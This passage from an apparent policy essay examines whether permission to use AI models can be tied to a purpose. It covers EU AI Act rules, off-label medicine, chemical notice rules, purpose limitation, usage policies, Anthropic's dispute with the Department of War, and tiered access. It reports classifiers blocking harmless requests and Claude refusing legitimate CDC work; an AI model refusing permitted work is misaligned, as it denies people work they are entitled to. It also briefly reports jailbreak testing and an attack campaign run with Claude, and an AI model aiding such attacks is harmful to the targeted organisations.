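- it substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- it changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

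The original provider then has to supply technical documents, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. It owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can put this prohibition in its terms, and a customer who ignores it will have a provider's duties without the developer's help.

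CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies these rules to hiring. CERRE is a European research centre, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper. In one example, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a recruiting tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even though it has not altered the model.

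The answer is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and some in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. But a high threshold would let a company screen applicants without safeguards, as long as it never formally adopted a screening tool.

AI agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision, make tying permission to a purpose harder. An agent with access to a company's records might do something that amounts to screening applicants, even though nobody chose that purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases.

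Providers can also define purposes to suit themselves. MLex's *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI bans CV screening on ChatGPT for everyone except a few valuable clients. It is unclear whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk. OpenAI could argue that it was offering two systems with different purposes.

### Why general-purpose models needed separate rules

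The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) describes a system's purpose as one of the draft's foundations. Regulators could classify a system as high or low risk if they knew what it was for. A general-purpose system has no particular intended purpose, so regulators could not clearly classify it this way. Its developer might have escaped the main duties, leaving them to smaller companies that built products on the system and knew much less about it.

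Lawmakers then struggled to define such systems. Uuk and colleagues thought a definition in a 2022 draft might cover linear regression, a simple statistical method. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the draft definition and 13% were unsure.

The final Act therefore places some duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models are for. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

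A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider of the model too. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reports that Commission guidance of July 2025 limits this to certain modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the usual threshold at further training that takes a third of the computing power used for the original model. The hospital's staff discovered the dementia inference by typing a question, which involves no training. Adopting the new use could therefore make the hospital the provider of a high-risk *system*, but would not make it the provider of the *model*.

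Most of the rules about purpose are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
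| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties and Article 25 for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties and Article 25 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

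As of December 2026, a company that turns a chatbot into a recruiting tool does not yet have any of the duties in Article 25. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Discovering a capability does not change a system's design, so it would not end the exemption on its own.

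National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The new ban on intimate images covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems, whatever their stated purpose, whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. These safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that people observe or report, so the provider may have to act on a discovery made after release. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the forbidden purpose.

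### Off-label use of medicines and devices

In the United States, a drug company that wants to sell a medicine proposes uses for it and tests it for them. If the evidence is good enough, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves those uses, and the label lists them. Doctors may then prescribe the medicine for other uses, which is called *off-label use*. This is lawful because the FDA regulates the sale of medicines, while the states license doctors and supervise how they practise.

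Off-label use lets doctors act on discoveries before a regulator does. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. The following year, researchers reported that it helped some patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and doctors began to prescribe it for them. The FDA approved it for myeloma in 2006. Patients would probably have waited years longer if doctors had been allowed to prescribe it only for approved uses.

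But a doctor's judgement is an imperfect substitute for testing, because doctors also prescribe medicines off-label with much less evidence. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of US use of 160 common medicines was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

The company that makes the medicine, however, may not promote an unapproved use, and must normally submit new evidence to the FDA before adding that use to the label. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, a subsidiary of Pfizer, agreed to pay $430 million for promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses such as bipolar disorder. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from advertisements and sales talks as well as from its label. Since 2021, its rules have made clear that a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its product off-label does not by itself create a new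 intended use.

The law on medical devices is similar and expressly protects doctors' freedom to use any legally marketed device for any condition. That protection led to a dispute over devices that electrically shock people to stop them from harming themselves or others. The FDA banned the devices for this purpose in 2020 but left other uses legal. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021, finding that the FDA could not forbid one use of a device that remained legal for others. Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that the FDA could ban a device for particular uses.

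Off-label prescribing has safeguards that most uses of AI lack. The doctor is trained, knows who the patient is and can lose a licence or face a lawsuit for careless treatment. Most users of a general-purpose model have no such licence and may not know the people they harm.

### Notice before a new use of a chemical

US chemicals law gives the government a larger role in defining a new use. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue a *significant new use rule* for a chemical. The agency considers how much of the chemical companies are likely to make, how they would handle and dispose of it, and whether the use would change or increase people's exposure.

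A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes, imports or processes the chemical for a use covered by the rule. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the company must also wait for the EPA to review the risks and reach a decision. The EPA can allow the use, restrict it or forbid it. Companies that start without giving notice can face penalties.

Some of these rules list particular uses. In 2019 the EPA issued one for asbestos products that had disappeared from the US market, including roofing felt and vinyl floor tiles. Before the rule, a company could have started making some of them again without telling the agency. Other rules cover any use except those the manufacturer described when it first submitted the chemical for review. This wording works better for unforeseen uses because the EPA does not have to think of them first.

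A use that has already begun is harder to control in this way, because the EPA does not treat an existing use as new. Companies normally have to plan before producing a chemical for a new market, so they have time to give notice. With an AI model, discovery and first use often happen together, so an agency would have to issue such a rule before release or define the new use as something that takes longer to start, such as selling a product that relies on the capability.

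Suppliers also help enforce the rules. They generally have to make sure their customers know about a significant new use rule, and must act if they learn that a customer is breaking it. The developer of a hosted model could do something similar, because it can warn customers and close their accounts.

### Purpose limitation for trained models

None of these laws restricts an AI model to the purpose for which people gave its training data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose such a rule in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. They developed the proposal in articles published in 2024 and 2025.

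Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a research group at a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from speech. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to help improve diagnosis. The researchers remove the details that identify the patients, and the model works. On their project's website, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier ask what would happen if a company that evaluates job interviews obtained the model. An employer could then reject applicants whose voices suggested depression, and the patients would have helped build a tool for discriminating against people like themselves.

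The example is plausible. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with both researchers, mentions a company that offers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find a gap in the GDPR by following the data through three steps:

1. The hospital collects and uses the patients' recordings for training. The GDPR applies, and the hospital must respect the purpose it gave the patients.
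2. The hospital stores the trained model. If neither the training data nor the model can identify anyone, the GDPR no longer applies, so the hospital can sell either of them for another purpose.
3. The company uses the model on an applicant. The GDPR applies again because the company is processing that person's voice. But the applicant was never one of the patients, and may have to agree to the analysis to be considered for the job.

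The gap may be narrower than this suggests. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to some models in the second step. It would not apply to an anonymous model, which is the case Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe.

They find a different gap in the AI Act. Most of its duties for AI systems begin when someone puts a system on the market or into use, and the Act does not treat selling a model for a new purpose as a risk in itself. The company in the example would have to meet the rules for hiring systems once they apply, but it would not have to show that the patients had provided their recordings for anything like hiring.

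Under their proposed rule, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would also have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. This second requirement would stop the interview company from obtaining the recordings and training its own detector.

Several duties would support the rule:

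- **Tracing the data.** Anyone who trains or reuses a model must find out why its training data were collected.
- **Assessing other uses.** They must also assess the risks of possible later uses, including uses they do not intend.
- **Registering risky models.** If the assessment finds a high-risk use, the developer must enter the model in a public database. A supervisory body, possibly the AI Office, would check that later uses fit the registered purpose.
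- **Waiting before open release.** The developer of a registered model could not publish its parameters until the supervisory body agreed. The body could require the developer to keep the model on its own servers and give access only for suitable purposes.

This is much stricter than some other proposals for a register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models report basic information before deployment and confirm or update it twice a year. Governments would learn more about the models, but developers would not need a licence and registration would not limit what people could use the models for.

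Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main argument is about power. A company can use a model trained on a few hundred patients to make a guess about anyone whose voice it can record. A rejected applicant may never learn that the company did this, and could find it hard to prove. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want public control over who may have the model, before anyone uses it on a particular person.

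They also argue that people will stop volunteering for research if they cannot trust that their data will serve the agreed purpose, and De Vries and colleagues' survey of US adults gives this some support. Critics reply that purpose limits prevent unexpected discoveries, which are a main reason for analysing large datasets. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule would help research by protecting its results from abuse. Their answer is persuasive when a hospital sells a model to an employer, but less so when another hospital wants to use the model to study a related illness.

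In that second case, much depends on how strictly regulators read the rule. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes say a new use must match the original purpose and sometimes only that it must be compatible with it. They criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because controllers apply vague criteria to themselves. A supervisory body could apply the test more independently, but would still have to decide what counts as compatible. Much also depends on how broadly the original purpose is worded. "Medical care", their example of a purpose, would cover far more than "detecting depression".

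The required assessment is also weak because developers can assess only the uses they can imagine, so a model with an undiscovered capability might never enter the register. The basic limit would still forbid a use outside the stated purpose, but the supervisory body would be less likely to notice it.

The rule would also protect job applicants from only some depression detectors. A company could pay volunteers to record their voices for the stated purpose of screening applicants. Using a model trained on those recordings to screen applicants would follow the rule and could do just as much harm. Applicants need protection from the use itself, whatever the model's origin. EU law already provides some. It forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of disability, and the AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work, though lawyers could disagree about whether depression counts as an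 emotion. Purpose limitation does more to protect the patients, whose trust the first company abused.

Both researchers developed the idea for models trained on identifiable collections of data, although they want it to cover general-purpose models too. It is harder to say whether a limit on purpose can work for a model trained on much of the public web.

### One unforeseen use under five rules

Suppose a neurologist finds that the depression detector also recognises early signs of Parkinson's disease in speech. Nobody planned this use, but many patients would welcome it. The table shows how each of the five approaches would treat this use and the screening of job applicants if lawmakers applied them to trained models.

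| Approach | Detecting Parkinson's disease | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation for models, read strictly | Forbidden if patients gave recordings only for work on depression | Forbidden |
| Compatibility test, as in the GDPR | Probably allowed, because both uses help doctors to diagnose illness | Probably forbidden |
| Article 25 of the AI Act | Allowed if whoever changes the purpose meets any duties of a provider | Allowed on the same terms, unless a ban applies |
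| Notice, as for chemicals | Allowed after notice and review if a rule covers it, otherwise allowed at once | The same |
| Professional judgement, as in off-label use | Left to the neurologist | Not covered, because no doctor is treating the applicant |

A strict limit is the easiest to apply, but it would block both the neurologist and the employer. The compatibility test separates the two uses best, if someone other than the employer applies it. Under Article 25, an employer with enough money for testing and paperwork could go ahead with a use that the patients would have hated.

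Notice and professional judgement work better when new uses are few and the people who start them are easy to identify. A chemical company knows when it is entering a new market, and a neurologist knows that a depression test was not designed to find Parkinson's disease. But an office worker who asks a general assistant which of two candidates sounds more cheerful may not realise that this is a new use.

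## Whether a purpose limit can bind a general-purpose model

An employer that approves a general assistant for drafting emails has given purpose-bound permission. The assistant can still compare job applicants, and each newly discovered capability gives staff more things to try. Someone who doubts that purpose limits can work for general-purpose models could argue as follows:

1. A purpose limit covers only purposes that someone named in advance.
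2. A capability found later makes possible uses that nobody named.
3. The limit therefore either excludes those uses by default or admits them through wide wording.
4. Excluding them by default loses their benefits, and nobody can enforce the exclusion where the purpose of a request is invisible.
5. Wording wide enough to admit uses that nobody thought of limits nothing.
6. So a purpose limit on a general-purpose model either fails or is empty.

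The conclusion follows from the premises, but premises 2 to 5 are open to objection, and premise 1 doesn't cover limits that name forbidden purposes instead of permitted ones.

### New capabilities and old purposes

Uuk and colleagues provide some support for premise 2. They argue that nobody can confine a system with unforeseen abilities to a fixed set of tasks. However, their argument is about what the system can do, while permission concerns what people may do with it. A hospital can forbid staff to use its model to check patients for dementia, even though it cannot easily remove the model's ability to identify possible cases.

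A new capability can also serve an old purpose. Suppose a bank has permission to use a model to protect its own software. If staff discover that the model can find flaws in the mathematics behind the bank's digital signatures, much as Claude Mythos Preview did with HAWK, the permission already covers that work. A purpose describes why people use a model, so the bank doesn't have to rewrite it when staff find a new way to achieve it. But the people who approved the purpose had evidence only about the old methods, so the bank should test the new one before relying on it.

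### A middle way between refusal and wide wording

Premise 3 leaves out the compatibility test in data protection law. Under that test, a hospital could be allowed to search for dementia but not to sell the results to an insurer, even though its original permission mentioned neither use.

The decision then rests with whoever applies the test, so the stated purpose no longer binds anyone by itself. It still gives that person something to compare the new use with, but the comparison works only if the purpose is fairly definite. A committee can judge how far a use is from "summarising discharge letters for family doctors", but it would learn almost nothing by comparing it with "improving productivity", which could include ranking job applicants.

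Someone also has to stop and apply the test. A hospital that plans to search every letter for signs of dementia will probably hold meetings and set a budget, which gives people a chance to ask whether the new purpose is acceptable. A worker who types a question into an assistant has no similar occasion to ask, so the test suits uses that an organisation adopts deliberately, but many smaller uses are never checked.

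### What it costs to exclude new uses

The benefits lost under premise 4 depend on how long the exclusion lasts. Patients wait no more than a month if a committee can approve a new use in that time, but they may never benefit if nobody has the job of considering new uses. A month's delay in searching for dementia would do little harm, because the disease usually develops over years. The same delay could be disastrous if a model had just become able to repair a flaw that criminals were already exploiting.

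The claim that nobody can enforce the exclusion is weaker when a system has a narrow job. A hospital could give staff a screen with one button that sends a chosen letter to the model and returns a summary. Staff would have nowhere to type a question about dementia, and anyone who pressed the button would almost certainly want a summary. The hospital also knows who its staff are, can record what they do, and can discipline them under their contracts.

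Calling a system narrow does not stop people from using it for other purposes. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but players could type anything, which gave them access to GPT-3's other capabilities. To make a purpose limit hold, the deployer has to restrict what people can enter and what the system returns. These restrictions remove much of the flexibility for which people buy general-purpose models. The loss is small for a tool that writes discharge letters but large for a programmer's assistant.

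### Permitted and forbidden purposes

Premise 5 is true only of very wide wording, such as a permission for "any business use", which excludes almost nothing. A permission for "patient care" is broad, but it still excludes helping an insurer set prices. UK Biobank's "health-related research" turned out to include studies by insurers, so wide wording can admit uses people thought they had ruled out.

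Another approach is to permit every use except those on a list. Suppose Hospital A lets staff use its model only to summarise discharge letters, while Hospital B allows anything except assessing staff, passing patients' information to outsiders, and acting on a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. The table shows how the two rules would treat four uses that staff discover later.

| New use | Hospital A | Hospital B |
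|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter for a patient | Excluded until the hospital approves it | Allowed |
| Looking for signs of dementia in letters | Excluded until the hospital approves it | Allowed if a doctor checks the result |
| Guessing from emails which nurses may resign | Excluded until the hospital approves it | Forbidden |
| Working out from writing style which patient sent an anonymous complaint | Excluded until the hospital approves it | Allowed, because nobody thought to forbid it |

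Hospital B's list works better for most new capabilities. Its ban on assessing staff describes a kind of harm without mentioning any technique, so it applies to methods nobody had imagined when the hospital wrote it. The hospital can also start using helpful new capabilities, such as translation, at once.

The anonymous complaint shows that a forbidden list covers only the harms its writers thought of. Hospital B can add a rule later, but by then a patient may already have lost their anonymity. Hospital A's rule is safer where even one mistake would be serious, while Hospital B's is better where most new uses are likely to be harmless and people can correct the mistakes.

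A critic could fairly say that Hospital B has replaced permission tied to a purpose with blanket permission subject to exceptions. The argument succeeds against a general assistant that accepts any question and has only a vague approved purpose, but not against a narrow system such as the one-button summariser. It also does not address bans on particular harms, although a ban on a harmful purpose is no easier to enforce than a list of permitted purposes if nobody can see what a request is for.

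### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a clinic's programmer gives a model the code of an appointment-booking program and asks it to find any flaw that would let an outsider read patients' records, so that the programmer can repair it. The code is public, so a criminal can send the model the same file and the same question in order to steal the records. The correct answer is the same for both. The repair and the theft happen later, on computers that the model's developer cannot see.

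A filter that examines only these requests cannot tell which come from criminals and which from defenders. If 1,000 people send the same request and ten are criminals, the filter can stop all ten only by also refusing the 990 defenders. If it blocks half the requests at random, it will stop about five criminals and 495 defenders. A more accurate filter would not help, because the difference lies in the senders' intentions. Asking senders to state a purpose adds little, since the developer cannot check what they write.

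The user's purpose is easier to infer from other requests. Someone who asks for a complete attack on a particular hospital's live system is much less likely to be defending it. Filters can therefore use how dangerous a request is as a rough substitute for its purpose.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company does this. It published the account on 30 June 2026, just before restoring access to its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension. The company's automatic filters, or classifiers, treat cybersecurity requests according to how harmful they look:

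- The classifiers allow requests that look very clearly safe.
- They block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin".
- They block ambiguous requests, such as finding security flaws, which may be for defence.
- They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks on software.

The clinic's programmer would fall into the ambiguous group and get no answer from Fable 5, although Anthropic wants to support the programmer's purpose. Requests that are further from any attack can also fall within the safety margin. Anthropic sets this margin deliberately, because classifiers make mistakes and a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through.

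Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other capabilities widely. An improved classifier introduced in June also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many harmless requests its classifiers block, so it is hard to judge whether the margin is the right size.

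When the classifiers block a request, the user is told and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the programmer may still get help. The programmer would get Fable 5's full abilities only if their employer were one of the trusted organisations with access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic would then rely on what it knows about the organisation, since the request would be no more informative.

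A model's refusals can also block users whose purpose is obviously legitimate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners so that the agency could use the model for its work. Anthropic could fix the problem because it knew who was making the requests, which Claude could not properly take into account.

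### Usage policies and open-weight licences

Contracts can address purpose directly because they can govern what people do with an answer after they receive it. Developers of hosted models normally make customers accept a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. A customer who promises not to use a model for theft breaks that promise by using its answer to steal, even if the request looked innocent. If the developer finds out, it can close the customer's account.

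A developer may discover a breach of its usage policy too late to prevent it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company closed the group's accounts as it identified them, but only after the attacks had begun. Such reports cover only the misuse that developers detect, so they are limited evidence of how well usage policies work overall.

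Some open-weight models have similar restrictions in their licences. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, has a licence that forbids giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, among other uses. Anyone who passes on a modified version must keep the restrictions. A hospital with a cautious legal department would probably not use BLOOM to look for dementia, even though no technical barrier would prevent it.

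Licences seem likely to influence mainly companies and public bodies that have reputations to protect and can be sued. People with less to lose can ignore them. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but in 2024 researchers linked to China's army described a military chatbot they had built on one of the models. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back, and it might never have known about the chatbot if the researchers had not published. That November, Meta made an exception to allow US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Little is publicly known about how often developers try to enforce such licences.

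### Anthropic's two forbidden uses

The most important recent test of a contractual limit involved the US government, a customer powerful enough to refuse it. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security work.

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not see how the department used the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

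The department did not at first treat these restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

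On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

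Anthropic gave different reasons for each ban. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, and that he was not questioning the department's military expertise. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

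The argument about surveillance bears on premise 5. Permission for "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the only limit. Suppose an agency lawfully holds millions of scattered records that its staff could never read together. If a model can combine them into a profile of each person, the agency may gain a power that legislators never considered. A ban on mass surveillance would still apply, whatever new capability made the surveillance possible.

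The argument about weapons is different because it concerns something Claude cannot yet do well enough, so it supports a ban until tests show the model is reliable. Anthropic also objected that dropping the limits would contradict its founders' purpose in creating the company, and testing would not remove that objection.

### The department's reasons

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The department held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that the armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

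That uncertainty is a reasonable concern, because people could disagree about when surveillance counts as "mass" or a weapon as autonomous. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. This would be a poor way to authorise an urgent operation. A contract could instead define the forbidden uses more precisely and settle exceptions in advance, although no definition would cover every case.

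Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

The evidence before the court makes sabotage of a running model look unlikely. The models Anthropic had supplied did not change on their own, and Anthropic could not see, alter or shut them down. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The department's lawyers eventually accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that the department could not trust the company.

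Both sides relied on the fact that nobody fully understands what these models will do. Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable for certain uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that Claude might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability can therefore justify limits on use, but a customer can also treat it as a reason not to depend on the company that sets those limits.

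### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official views on AI and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law used for the designation before her, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The day after Hegseth signed that designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was hostile.

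On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority held that the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The law could therefore apply to a company that has no bad intentions. CCIA warns that the decision undermines suppliers' freedom to set contract terms.

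The majority also rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas noted that the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the department kept buying from it. The department acted only when contract talks failed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

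Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes two parts of the court's opinion that matter for purpose limits. Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. The court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using systems "trapped in amber". The court also allowed the department to exclude Claude entirely without a "granular inquiry into every possible use". Checking one purpose at a time would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty, much the same problems that led biobanks to give up specific consent.

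Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about the law's scope. She thought Congress had aimed it at deliberate, deceptive subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Her reading fits the facts better in one respect, since Anthropic had stated both bans in its contract terms and offered to leave.

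The appeals court's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

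A victory for Anthropic would not require the department to accept the company's two bans. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September. Hegseth had told the company in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. A developer's contract can prevent a forbidden use of its model, but the customer can still buy a similar model from a competitor that allows that use.

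## Access granted to some users before others

Anthropic could not see what the Department of War did with Claude, but it knew who the customer was. Many developers are in this position, and some now grant permission based on who the user is, giving certain people access to a model, or to its most dangerous capabilities, before everyone else.

This kind of permission can cover undiscovered capabilities because nobody has to list the uses in advance. The developer relies instead on the user to be honest and to keep thieves out of the account.

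### From staged release to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it first published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. This became known as *staged release*. Some research partners received larger versions early, but everyone else got each version at the same time. In August, two computer scientists built and published their own copy of the full model, before OpenAI released the original.

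*Structured Access*, a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, describes an alternative to GPT-2's staged release, in which the developer hosts the model and lets people use it under controls. The developer can give different people different degrees of access and can stop them from copying or modifying the model. Each stage of GPT-2's release made files available for anyone to download, whereas a developer using structured access never has to release the files.

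### One model with two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train a competing one), and they pass the requests they block to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, so most people would notice little difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

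In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A successor, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted organisations in both fields, and Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for each.

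Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a window for repairing flaws before similar models become generally available or reach criminals. It also explains a way to help people without vetting each of them. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs. The purpose limit holds because they cannot give the model their own instructions, as with the hospital's one-button summariser.

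### What the developers check

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Main checks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Photo identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure logins | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | The same, plus evidence of genuine security work, background checks on staff and tighter control of devices | Up to 75 |
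| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, for which Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must show a working security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a scheme, in place for at least a year, that pays people to report flaws. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. A small testing firm without formal accreditation needs, among other things, a year-old business registration and two certified testers.

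Some of these checks are stronger than others. Anthropic can look up a business registration or an accreditation in a public register, but it relies on applicants' own statements that they carry out background checks and control their devices.

Purpose still matters when users apply for access. Applicants describe their work, and approval covers only their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately allows them to serve clients. Extortion and the mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier. Applicants must send documents to support their stated purpose, so a reviewer can judge it better than a filter can judge a single request.

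An earlier October version of Anthropic's page gives reasons for refusing applicants. The company considers whether local law could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That version also says each tier includes "new models moving forward", so an organisation that passes the checks once can receive later models whose capabilities nobody had tested when it applied.

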